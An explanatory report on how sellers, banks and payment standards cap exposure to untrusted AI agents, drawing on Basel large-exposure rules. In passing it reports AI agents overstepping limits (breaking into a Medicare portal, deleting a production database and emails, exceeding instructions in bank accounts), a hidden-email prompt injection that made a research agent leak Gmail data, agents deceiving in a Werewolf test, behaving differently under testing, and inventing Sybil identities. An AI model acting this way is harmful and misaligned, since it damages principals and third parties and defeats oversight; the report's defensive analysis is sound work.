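# Exposure limits for organizations that deal with untrusted AI agents

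## What is an exposure to an AI agent, and why limit it?

An exposure limit is a ceiling on how much an organization can lose to any one party it deals with. Banks set such limits on borrowers, and wholesalers set them on shops that buy on credit, usually after checking their accounts, references and payment record. Increasingly, the party placing an order is an AI agent, a system built on a language model that plans, acts through software tools and reacts to the results with little human approval. An exposure limit still works when a stranger runs the agent, even though most of the usual checks do not.

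Suppose an AI purchasing agent orders $5,000 of goods on 30-day credit through a kitchen equipment distributor's website. The agent acts on the authority of a firm the distributor has never heard of. That firm is the agent's principal, and the agent and principal together are the distributor's counterparty, the other side of the transaction. The distributor ships the order, and the agent reorders the same amount every week. When the fifth shipment leaves the warehouse on day 28, no invoice has yet come due, and the counterparty owes $25,000.

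That $25,000 is the distributor's exposure, the most it could lose at that moment if the counterparty failed or turned against it. A list of late payers would not show this exposure on day 28, because nobody is late. The distributor can calculate its exposure from its own books, without estimating the probability of a loss. An expected loss requires that estimate (a 2% chance of default on $25,000 comes to $500), which would be hard to make for a firm with no history and an agent of unknown make. With an exposure limit of $15,000, the distributor would have held back the fourth shipment until the first payment arrived.

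Exposure can also grow faster when the buyer is an agent. A human buyer might take a month to run up five unpaid orders, while an agent can place forty in an afternoon, bringing the unpaid total to $200,000 before the first invoice is due.

Some of the losses an AI agent can cause never appear on an invoice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, describes how in June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI says this included no patient records. The work this created for the government included an investigation of the portal, a taskforce and, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026), an order to departments to urgently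 review the security of their outdated computer systems. An organization has to count this sort of exposure in records, permissions or days of outage, and limit it by capping what an outside agent can reach.

### Where other people's agents turn up

The distributor deals with an agent as a customer, and may not know that the customer is an agent. Consumers' agents are starting to appear as users of services that companies built for people, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, prepared for the Australian government. A company can offer agents a separate interface, but an undeclared agent can still use the one meant for people, and capable agents can increasingly solve the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. A policy of not dealing with agents is therefore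 hard to enforce, and a seller that has adopted one may still have agents as customers.

An agent can also be a supplier, or part of a tool that the organization's own software calls. The exposure is then whatever the organization has prepaid, the data it has handed over, and the damage it would do by acting on a bad answer. An agent may also have written the supplier's tool. Research by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later on servers that offer tools to agents through MCP, a common protocol.

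The exposure that is hardest to track comes from an organization's own agents dealing with other parties' agents. A procurement agent can negotiate with a seller's agent and commit its organization to a purchase, perhaps without any employee having read the terms. Once the seller has received that commitment, the buyer cannot withdraw it alone. It needs the seller's cooperation, a dispute process or a court, all of which run at human speed. An exposure limit therefore has to be checked before the agent makes the commitment.

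Exposures to AI agents are less common in mid-2026 than the talk about them would suggest. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents to recommend purchases, which humans then made, although technology firms and payment systems were working to automate that last step. The Gradient Institute's interviews with companies similarly suggest that most agents that deal with outsiders do narrow, tightly restricted work, such as answering customer queries or extracting data from submitted documents. Walmart uses agents from a firm called Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set parameters, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers.

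### Why checking the agent is not enough

Organizations need exposure limits because they cannot reliably find out whether an agent deserves trust. One reason is that no widely trusted body issues identities to AI agents. A commercial platform can issue credentials to the agents it hosts, but somebody who runs an agent on their own machine has no comparable issuer, and nobody can compel them to find one. An agent that has defaulted under one name can return under another. The number of agents is also a poor guide to how many principals are behind them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals for more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly ninety agents per person. Reid and colleagues cite this case as some evidence of fabricated identities. Some of those people may have had honest reasons for running so many agents,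 but an outsider cannot tell from the count.

The model inside the agent is also hidden. The best evidence comes from the resale market. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial services that sell access to well-known language models under those models' names. They tested 24 endpoints (the addresses to which customers' software sends requests) by comparing the answers with a fingerprint of the genuine model. Eleven failed, and three more deviated substantially. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered about 84% correctly through the official channel and about 37% through the resellers. The failure rate should not be read as typical of ordinary suppliers, because these were gray-market sellers, and individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17 that the researchers identified. The researchers also warn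 that an endpoint that passes their test during one period may serve something else in the next, and that limitation applies to ordinary suppliers too.

A supplier can also cheat on only a small share of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) models a provider that sends each request to a cheaper substitute with some probability and to the advertised model otherwise. If that probability is 5%, an auditor who sends 20 test prompts has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never reaching the substitute. When the substitute does answer, the auditor still has to recognize it from the text alone. This is harder because an honest supplier's model can change too. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found that the configuration behind an unchanged model name drifts and rotates through many states even when the provider considers the model the same.

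*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports good results from identifying a model by which tools it calls and how often, a pattern set by training, instead of by its text. Comparing this pattern with that of the claimed model caught every substitution in 630 test pairs. The method wrongly flagged honest providers 7% of the time when they had added instructions of their own. So a buyer that can probe a supplier's agent, and has the genuine model for comparison, can learn a good deal about what it is buying. The distributor, however, only receives purchase orders and cannot run experiments on the agent that sends them. Even if it could identify the exact model, it would not know what the principal had told that model to do.

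The remaining evidence is the agent's conduct, such as good behavior in a trial or on-time payment for six small orders. Both are weak evidence about a large seventh order, because a counterparty that plans to default has every reason to pay for the small ones first. Some models also behave differently in testing than in real use, which Breeden raised as a worry for central banks. One successful attempt is enough to show that an agent can talk a sales system into an unauthorized discount, but to show that it can't, a tester would have to try everything, possibly against an agent that hides the ability until the trial is over.

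Early results collected by Reid and colleagues are discouraging for organizations that hope to have their own agents do the judging. WOLF is a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy among them. Agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, though the game is roughly balanced between competent humans. In another experiment, a single persuasive adversary in a group debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Newer models may detect deception better, but they may also deceive better, so it is not clear which side gains.

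Asking an agent's developer would not fully resolve the uncertainty either. The Australian prime minister's department (PM&C) concluded in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* that even the companies that build advanced AI do not know the full extent of its risks.

### Who governs the other side

How much of this matters depends on what rules, if any, bind the two agents. The Gradient Institute's framework sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

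| Tier | Who governs | What trust rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organization governs every agent | Knowing where each agent came from | A company's internal help-desk agents |
| Federated | Several organizations share a set of rules | The shared framework or a mediator | Sellers' pricing agents on one marketplace |
| Open | No one governs the whole | Verification, or nothing | An agent buying from strangers on the public web |

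In the first tier, an organization can inspect, reconfigure or switch off any agent involved. In the second, it can do so only with its own agents, but it can appeal to an agreement and often to an operator who can settle disputes or expel a participant. In the third, open tier, it has neither an agreement nor an operator to appeal to. The tier depends on the arrangement and has little to do with how capable the agents are. The same purchasing agent is in the second tier if it buys from the distributor through a marketplace that vets buyers and enforces payment, and in the third if it orders through the distributor's public website with nobody to vouch for it.

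For that third tier, Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as untrusted, which means assuming it may be hostile even if it seems cooperative at first. In a single sentence, they recommend exposure limits and an explicit policy on which counterparties an organization's agents may engage with, at what stakes, after what verification, and with what grounds for withdrawal. The framework deliberately prescribes no particular controls, so the organization must decide how large a limit should be and what should count against it.

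An organization can still do business with a counterparty it treats as untrusted. The distributor can sell to a buyer that it assumes may be hostile, provided it has set a limit beforehand on how much it could lose.

### Four causes of loss and one ceiling

Say day 30 passes and no money arrives. The distributor can think of at least four explanations.

The agent may have made an error. Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database, and an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director while she watched. Those errors harmed the people the agents worked for. A purchasing agent that orders crates when its principal wanted single units would also harm the seller, who would have shipped goods that the principal never wanted and may not be able to pay for.

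An attacker may also have taken control of an honest firm's agent. The security company Radware showed that hidden text in an email was enough to make OpenAI's Deep Research agent leak data from a user's Gmail account, with no action by the user. The OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) records the case, and OpenAI has since patched the flaw. If an attacker used a hijacked agent to buy something, the seller would see an order from a real customer's real agent.

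The most obvious explanation is that the buyer acted in bad faith. It may never have meant to pay, and its good references may have come from identities it had made up, which is known as a Sybil attack. The principal need not have planned this. In the framework's example of such an attack, an agent comes up with the strategy of registering many identities that vouch for one another on its own.

Finally, the agent may have done exactly what its mandate allowed, but the principal wrote the mandate badly. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorizes its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, realizes during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and corrects the figure in its access system. The agent, which checked its authority only once, at the start, closes the deal above the corrected limit. The example combines a bad mandate with a software error, since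 the principal mistyped the number and the agent did not recheck it. Real cases will often be mixed like this, and the seller sees only that the buyer disowns the order.

The distributor mostly lacks the time and evidence to determine which explanation is right. The other side holds the relevant logs, and without a reliable identity nobody can tie their entries to a particular agent. Resolving the dispute through the law is not much quicker. Breeden listed dispute handling and liability for an agent's erroneous or fraudulent purchases among the biggest open issues for regulators and industry.

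The limit needs none of this. Let *E* be what the counterparty already owes, *q* the value of the new order and *L* the limit. The distributor ships only if

*E* + *q* ≤ *L*.

That line does not refer to the agent's competence, security or intentions, or to the wording of its mandate. With *L* at $15,000, the distributor loses at most $15,000 on unpaid goods, whether the agent malfunctioned, an attacker hijacked it, the firm was a fraud or someone typed an extra zero. The cause still matters afterwards for recovering the money and deciding whether to trade with that firm again.

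This limit applies to honest buyers too, so one who wants $40,000 of ovens must pay in advance or go elsewhere. It caps the loss from each default but doesn't make defaults less likely, so ten separate defaults at the limit still cost $150,000. If the ten buyers are one party, or run on one model with the same flaw, the seller can lose that sum in a single day. This is why agents that can fail together need a joint limit, and why some dealings need an automatic halt. The limit also covers only the losses included in *E*. If a distributor caps its unpaid invoices but lets the same purchasing agent query its whole customer database through the order portal, its larger exposure remains unlimited.

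## What limits do organizations already put on agents?

The distributor's $15,000 ceiling restricts somebody else's agent. Most limits in use in late 2026 instead restrict how much of its own principal's money an agent can spend, and they give much less protection to the shop, bank or supplier on the other side. The main exception is a group of large US financial firms, which in October 2026 refused to let outside agents move money at all. For each scheme, it helps to ask whose loss it caps, whether it adds up exposure across agents, and who can override it.

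### How a payment mandate works

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard that Google announced in September 2025 and has since donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Its central device is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy and pay. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example in which an agent may buy one pair of sneakers, from one shop, for at most $200, within an hour of the user's approval. If the user does not wait around to approve the final purchase, it runs like this:

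1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate names the sneakers and the shop. The payment mandate sets the $200 maximum and names the shop as the only permitted payee.
2. A screen that runs ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows both mandates to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. The software signs them and adds the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. The user can now leave.
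3. The agent fills a cart at the shop, and the shop signs the contents and the price, $199.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that cart. Each contains a hash (a short code computed from the shop's signed cart), so nobody can transfer the approval to a different cart.
5. The agent sends its payment mandates to whoever holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks the price against the maximum and the shop against the list, then releases a payment token.
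6. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks the cart against the user's conditions.
7. The shop's payment processor checks the payment mandate again and takes the money. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

None of these checks relies on the agent's judgment. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the AP2 specification, assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text diverts an agent from its task, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. It requires deterministic code to do the checking, even where the shop uses an agent of its own. A hijacked agent might still choose badly among the products its user allowed, but it could not pay $2,000 for one.

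A user can also sign a mandate for repeated purchases with a budget. The wallet then rejects any payment that would bring the agent's total spending under that mandate above the budget. This is the distributor's rule, *E* + *q* ≤ *L*, applied to the buyer's money instead of the seller's. However, each mandate's spending is counted separately, so a firm that signs ten mandates of $1,000 has put $10,000 at risk. AP2 has no constraint that limits the total across mandates.

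Even within one mandate, part of the protection depends on the agent following the specification. A hijacked agent might try to use one approval for two carts at once. The specification forbids an agent to present a second purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first, but refusing the duplicate is optional for wallets, card networks and processors.

AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units. The maximum for a payment is counted in cents, so the sneaker mandate's ceiling appears as 20000, but the sample entry for the same field is 100.50 and the sample budget is 1000.00. A developer who took 20000 to mean dollars would authorize a hundred times the intended amount, which is the kind of mistake a limit is supposed to prevent. Version 0.2 is an early draft, and the inconsistency is easy to fix.

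The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a companion standard for placing orders through agents, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. The checkout mandate is evidence that a user authorized those goods on those terms, which would help the distributor if a buyer later disowned an order, but it does not limit how much the distributor can lose. AP2 leaves the settling of disputes to others. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that card network rules written for human buyers currently put the loss from a disputed agent purchase on the merchant by default. If forty agents, each with a valid $5,000 mandate, buy from the distributor in one afternoon, the distributor has been paid, but $200,000 of sales are open to dispute, and no mandate refers to any of the others.

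Under UCP's negotiation rules, mandates also apply only where both the business and the platform behind the agent support them. An agent that uses the distributor's ordinary website may have no mandate to show.

### Cards, wallets and store accounts for agents

Card companies attach the limit to the card number. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets holders of Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards authorize an agent to complete purchases. Reid and colleagues describe Visa Intelligent Commerce and Stripe's wallet for agents as equivalent infrastructure from the same period. As the law firm Freshfields explains in *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), the network generally gives the agent a single-purpose token in place of the real card details, and the cardholder sets spending and usage controls on the token.

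FIS Global, a large payments processor, endorsed virtual cards for agents in October 2026. These cards have a spending limit, a list of permitted merchants and an automatic expiry date. For example, a firm might give its purchasing agent a card that holds $500, works at two office suppliers and expires on Friday. An attacker who hijacked the agent could waste at most $500 before Friday and could not send the money to his own shop. Cross stresses that the payment system has to enforce these limits, because an agent hijacked by malicious text may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

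Freshfields also describes pre-funded "AI wallets", from which an agent can spend without asking for approval each time. A wallet sets a firmer cap than a mandate because the principal can lose no more than the balance. If five agents draw on one wallet, the balance also caps their combined spending, so nobody has to track the total.

Agent Pay helps the merchant mainly by showing that an agent made the purchase, which the merchant's bank and the card issuer can also see. The distributor could use that signal to put its own ceiling on agent orders, but the scheme doesn't set one for it. The issuer may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper had authorized, a problem that a panel at a US banking conference discussed in November. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney there wanted AI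 providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. If that became the rule, merchants would have less to fear from a valid-looking order that the buyer rejects.

In October 2026, Walmart announced Agent Profiles, a store account setting due to launch the following month. Customers will be able to set a spending limit for an agent or require their own approval before it completes a purchase. Walmart will enforce the limit that the customer chooses. The approval option also helps Walmart, because customers will find it harder to dispute orders they personally approved, and the merchant would otherwise probably bear the loss. However, Walmart cannot tell from one customer's $300 limit how much it could lose if a thousand customers' agents shared the same fault.

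### What four financial firms blocked in October 2026

Some bank customers give an agent their username and password instead of a special card or mandate, and the agent logs in as the customer. The bank then has to work out from behavior alone whether a person or a program is moving the money. This problem became urgent when Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant with financial features, in September 2026.

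JPMorgan Chase's policy is narrower than the headlines about it. On an earnings call on October 13, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. Its chief financial officer said it blocks *some* credential-sharing services that let agents move money (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). A spokesperson said the bank refuses a third-party agent when it detects one using a customer's credentials (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, 2026). The bank still supports data sharing through open banking providers, which pass account information to other apps with the customer's permission.

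*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not allow third-party agents to log in to customer accounts or carry out transactions directly on its digital platforms. Customers can still give certain open banking providers limited, read-only access. Bank of America is restricting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

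The brokerage Charles Schwab is also blocking agents that log in on clients' behalf, though it still sees only dozens of attempts per week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Meanwhile, Schwab has begun a pilot in which traders connect one AI model to its systems through MCP. Schwab controls the authentication, and the model cannot move client funds (EconoTimes, 2026, *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*). The German bank Scalable Capital set slightly looser limits in August. Its customers can place trades through ChatGPT, Claude or Grok if they approve each one, but the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money.

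The US firms have thus set a limit of zero on transfers by outside agents but still let them read some account data. Reading also creates exposure, because an agent that can see balances and transactions can leak them. Unlike a payment, which a bank can sometimes reverse, a leak can't be undone.

### Safety, liability and idle deposits

The firms mainly argue that nobody controls the agent. Schwab's chief executive said that once a client gives a chatbot a password, neither the client nor the brokerage can fully control what it does, according to InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026). JPMorgan's executives added that customers could be liable if an agent using their credentials did something they didn't want. Bank of America worries that consumers may be unable to trace money an agent has moved.

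Public evidence of harm is limited. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on October 22 that major banks had found outside agents operating in customer accounts, that some had apparently exceeded their instructions, and that some had contacted bank call centers. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Morgan Stanley, which has also begun restricting agents, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

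No regulator has yet settled who pays when an agent exceeds its customer's limit. Freshfields suggests that UK regulators might borrow from their rules on payments that fraudsters trick customers into making. Under those rules, the sending firm reimburses the customer in most cases, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim. The cap doesn't apply to the total, so forty claims at the maximum would cost the firms £3.4 million.

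The banks also have a financial reason to keep agents away from deposits. US checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, while an assistant could automatically move a household's spare cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 would then earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, estimating that it would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year to pay 3% on the $1.6 trillion they hold in deposits that earn no interest. That is close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings. US lenders have raised the possibility of such outflows with regulators, who have privately welcomed the restrictions on agents.

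The safety argument may still be sincere. A rule against agents moving money stops both thefts and transfers to better savings accounts, so for now a bank would adopt the same policy whether it wanted to prevent theft or protect its margin. Once an agent could prove its authority and the customer approved each transfer, a bank that still blocked moves to a competitor's savings account would be protecting its margin. The economist also warned that widespread sweeping of deposits could weaken the funding banks use for lending. That is a serious concern, but the loss would come from customers using their own money as they wish, not from a counterparty that failed or cheated.

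Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, thinks the banks are right to limit or exclude agents as long as no verifiable credentials exist to identify the agents and their mandates (quoted in Daly, 2026, *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*). His organization is developing such credentials, so he has an interest in the matter, but his position implies that banks could lift their restrictions once the credentials exist.

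### Limits on one's own agent and on other people's

The schemes differ most in whose loss they cap.

| Limit | Whose loss it caps | Does it add up across agents? | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate | The user's; the shop gets evidence for disputes | No, each mandate has its own budget | The user, by signing another mandate |
| Agent card or wallet | The cardholder's | Only among agents that share the card or wallet | The cardholder |
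| Walmart Agent Profile | The customer's | Not across customers | The customer |
| Bank block on transfers | The customer's and the bank's | No need, since every agent's limit is zero | The bank; in effect, any agent it fails to detect |

In the first three rows, the principal can raise the limit. That is sensible for a cap on one's own agent, because the money is the principal's, but it is a serious weakness for the distributor. If the agent has malfunctioned or an attacker has hijacked it, the principal's cap also limits the damage to the seller. But a fraudulent principal can sign a mandate for any amount, and every check in AP2 will confirm that he authorized the purchase.

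Some hostile agents never present a payment. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note about criminals who allegedly used a team of three open-source agents to break into 27 or more organizations. Two of the organizations reportedly lost over 600,000 credit card records in total. A spending cap on the agents would not have protected these organizations, which needed their own limits on what an outsider could reach and how many records it could take.

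The banks' limit does protect an organization from other people's agents, and it is simple. A bank that allows agents nothing does not have to establish how many principals are behind them, even if rogue agents number in the thousands, as Dimon said they could. It only has to recognize that they are agents, which is difficult when they log in with a real customer's password. The distributor cannot copy this policy without losing the agents' business. Once it grants agents any credit, it needs a limit for each agent and a way to add up the credit given to agents with the same principal.

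### A policy without numbers and a number for a different purpose

Reid and colleagues come closest to recommending what the distributor needs. They propose a policy on whom an organization's agents may deal with, at what stakes, after what checks, and when to withdraw. Their one example of a reason to withdraw is anomalous behavior. Under such a policy, to use invented figures, the distributor might give the agent of any registered company up to $15,000 in credit after a check of the company register and one prepaid order. It would withdraw if an invoice were five days late or if orders arrived at ten times the buyer's usual rate.

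The figures in that example are invented because the framework supplies none. It also recommends hard limits (ones that block an action instead of just warning about it) on how fast an organization's own agents act, how many resources they consume in total and how often they call tools. An organization can set these limits per agent or for a whole group of agents working together. A group limit would catch a loss made up of small amounts from many agents. The framework describes choosing the thresholds as "non-trivial". Its counterparty policy is written for an organization that sends agents out, so a seller has to adapt it to incoming agents.

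*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a research experiment, set a numerical concentration limit for six AI models trading real money on prediction markets, where people bet on the outcomes of future events. Each model began with a separate $10,000 account and could put no more than 15% of the account's value into any one market, or $1,500 at the start. The limit was meant to stop a model from staking everything on one bet, so that it could keep trading after a loss. On Kalshi, one of the two exchanges, the models still lost between 16.0% and 30.8% over 57 days, which left even the worst with more than two-thirds of its money.

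A cap per market does not stop a model from making several bets that fail together. A model could put the maximum 15% of its account into each of six markets and the last 10% into a seventh, then lose everything if all seven depended on the same event. The separate accounts protected the operator more firmly. The software rejected any trade that a model could not pay for, and no model could borrow or move money between accounts. With six accounts of $10,000, the operator knew before the first trade that it could lose at most $60,000 on Kalshi.

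The 15% limit was meant to keep a model in the experiment after a bad bet. The distributor needs to survive losses from a bad customer, so it would have to set its limit as a percentage of its own capital, as bank rules do, rather than the agent's account.

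## How large may an exposure to one agent be?

Bank supervisors have for decades limited the size of an exposure relative to the lender's capital. The current international standard is *Large exposures*, from the Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors of the major economies agree on common rules. The committee issued it in 2014, and it took effect in 2019, according to the Financial Stability Institute's summary, *Large exposures standard* (2022). It is meant to cap what a bank could lose if one counterparty suddenly failed, so that the bank would survive.

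Banks already hold capital against their loans, but the ordinary capital rules treat a bank's lending as if it were made up of infinitely many tiny loans. If a bank makes 10,000 loans of $100,000 each and 2% of them default, it loses at most $20 million, a loss it can plan for. If it makes one loan of $1 billion with the same 2% risk, it will probably lose nothing but might lose the whole billion. The Basel Committee's consultation paper *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures* (2013) cites Johnson Matthey Bankers in Britain in 1984 and the Korean banking crisis of the late 1990s as failures caused by concentrated exposures.

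Under the standard, a bank's exposure to one counterparty, or to a group likely to fail together, may not exceed 25% of its Tier 1 capital. The limit is 15% between the world's largest banks, because the failure of one could spread to the others. An exposure of 10% or more counts as "large", and the bank must report it to its supervisor, along with its 20 biggest exposures whatever their size. A bank that breaches the limit must tell the supervisor immediately and correct the breach rapidly. The Federal Reserve adopted the same 25% and 15% limits for the largest US banks in 2018, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Approves Final Rule Setting Single Counterparty Credit Limit* (2018).

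Tier 1 capital is money that can absorb losses while a bank stays open. It consists mostly of what shareholders have paid in and the profits the bank has kept. Many countries used to base the limit on a broader measure of capital, part of which protects creditors only after the bank has failed. The committee chose Tier 1 capital because the limit is meant to keep the bank from failing. For a company like the distributor, the nearest equivalent is shareholders' equity, which is what the company owns minus what it owes.

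### How banks measure an exposure

A bank measures its exposure on a loan as roughly the loan's value in its accounts. For bonds and shares, it assumes they would be worth nothing if the issuer failed.

A bank's promises to lend also count toward its exposure, even before it lends any money. The bank multiplies each promise by a conversion factor, a percentage of at least 10% that depends on the type of promise. In 2013 the committee proposed counting most promises at 100%, and argued that a counterparty in trouble would draw as much as it could to avoid failing. Lower factors make sense for thousands of credit lines, because only some borrowers will draw on theirs in a given year, but an exposure limit is concerned with a single borrower in severe trouble. The final standard nevertheless uses the factors from the ordinary capital rules.

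By 2007, some European banks had promised investment vehicles emergency funding that totaled many times the banks' own capital. That November, the committee of EU bank supervisors acknowledged that the EU's large exposure rules allowed this (CEBS, 2007). The 25% limit gave those banks little protection because the way they counted exposures allowed such large promises.

The distributor makes the same kind of promise if it signs a contract granting a buyer $15,000 of credit. An agent can use the whole amount in seconds, so all $15,000 should count from the day of signing unless the distributor has kept the right to refuse each order. Similarly, EU rules counted certain low-risk promises as zero only if the bank checked before each drawing that it would stay within the limit. The distributor's test, *E* + *q* ≤ *L*, is a check of that kind.

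A bank may subtract from its exposure any cash or securities that a counterparty has pledged, after a discount in case their price falls. It generally may not subtract physical collateral such as machinery, because it could not seize and sell it quickly enough if the counterparty suddenly failed. A guarantee moves the exposure to the guarantor. If an insurer guarantees a $10 million loan, the bank counts $10 million against the insurer instead of the borrower. The committee had in mind the insurer AIG, which by 2008 had reportedly sold large amounts of credit protection to several major institutions. Similarly, if a marketplace guarantees payment for 200 buyers who each owe the distributor $15,000, the distributor has a $3 million exposure to the marketplace.

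Banks must also limit their exposure to borrowers they cannot identify. If a bank invests through funds and cannot find out whose debts they hold, it must treat all such exposures above a small threshold as debts of one "unknown client" and keep the total under the ordinary limit. The Basel Committee admitted that this assumption would often be unrealistic, but it wanted to give banks a strong reason to identify the borrowers. A seller could apply the same rule to orders from agents whose principals it cannot identify.

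### Why a good credit rating does not raise the limit

Basel's 25% limit applies equally to a bank's safest and riskiest corporate borrowers. Some banks wanted higher limits for highly rated counterparties. CEBS considered this in 2007 and concluded that the limit protects against unforeseen events, such as fraud, a government ban on a firm's products or the loss of a major customer, and that credit ratings usually do not reflect such events in advance.

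Even lending to companies with the top rating, AAA, carried risk, although there was little or no evidence of companies defaulting while they held it. Few companies ever reach that rating and keep it, so the data may be too thin to show the risk of default. More than 10% of AAA issuers could also expect to lose the rating within a year, which would cost their lenders money even without a default.

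A limit based on the distributor's own capital suits AI agents well because it requires no estimate of how likely a stranger's agent is to default. Default data are also scarcer for agents than for AAA-rated companies, because developers replace the underlying models every few months and no version builds up a long record.

The 25% limit is the same for a stranger as for a customer of twenty years, but the Basel Committee never meant it to be a bank's only limit. Credit officers set lower internal limits based on creditworthiness, and the 25% limit is a backstop in case they misjudge a borrower. The distributor needs both kinds of limit. Its $15,000 ceiling is an everyday limit for a buyer it knows nothing about, and it might allow an established customer $100,000. Its backstop is the amount that no customer may exceed, however well the relationship has gone.

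### Why agents should get no intraday exemption

The standard exempts governments, central banks and certain clearing business. Neither the limit nor the reporting rule applies to money that one bank owes another and repays the same day. The Basel Committee made this exception to avoid disrupting payments and settlement. Banks pass large sums to one another all day on behalf of customers. If a bank stopped dealing with another whenever the balance between them crossed 25%, it could delay wages and house purchases that had nothing to do with its own lending.

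The PRA's *Large Exposures (CRR)*, part of the rulebook of Britain's bank regulator, extends the idea somewhat. It does not count late receipts from payment services until the end of the following business day, or exposures from the ordinary settlement of share and bond trades for up to five business days.

The distributor cannot copy the intraday exemption, because it covers banks, which are identified, supervised and unlikely to collapse within a few hours. An untrusted agent can do its damage in minutes. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes how, in 2025 and 2026, coding agents wiped home directories and destroyed business-critical data through single tool calls. An outsider's agent with the same access could do the same.

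If the distributor added up its exposures only at closing time, an agent's forty orders in one afternoon would not count toward the limit until the evening. The reason for exempting exposures within the day doesn't apply to the distributor either, since holding back a shipment of ovens doesn't stall a payment system. The distributor should therefore count exposures to agents as soon as they arise, and it may also need a cap on how much an agent can cost it per minute.

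### What an agent could cost

Bank rules measure money owed or promised. An agent can also cause losses through the data and systems it can reach, so the distributor's measure needs four parts:

*E* = *G* + *P* + *C* + *A*

*G* is the value of goods delivered but not yet paid for. A card payment that the buyer can still dispute belongs here too.

*P* is whatever the distributor has paid or handed over in advance. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard for work done by AI agents and separates two kinds of job. In a fee-only job, such as preparing a report, the customer risks only the fee. Escrow, in which a third party holds the fee until the work passes inspection, removes even that exposure to the agent. In a fund-involving job, the agent must control the customer's money before anyone can check the result. A company that pays a $200 fee to have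 an agent exchange $200,000 of currency has an exposure of $200,200, and escrow for the fee would protect only the $200.

*C* covers commitments that the organization cannot cancel alone. If the distributor orders custom ovens from a factory because a buyer's agent asked for them, it still owes the factory if the buyer disappears. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, ranks such commitments as the hardest actions to insure. His system sorts an agent's actions into seven classes by facts such as whether the action moves money, binds an outside party or destroys data. Any action that binds an outsider goes into the top class, above large payments. He argues that an insurer can in principle price a monetary loss, but the agent's owner cannot reverse an obligation to a third party at any price.

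*A* is the worst loss the agent could cause with the access it has. It depends more on the access than on the agent. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* argues that the same model can cause very different losses for different customers, tasks and assets, and Chen's experiments also suggest this. His system approves actions only while enough money remains in a reserve set aside for losses. The reserve needed to release half of the authority that agents requested varied 22-fold across four settings, which included database changes, customer refunds and airline bookings. An estimate made for one system is therefore unreliable for another. The distributor has to list each permission, estimate what the worst use of it would cost, and add the estimates together unless one loss rules out another. For example, the losses from copying a database and deleting it should be added, because an agent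 can do both.

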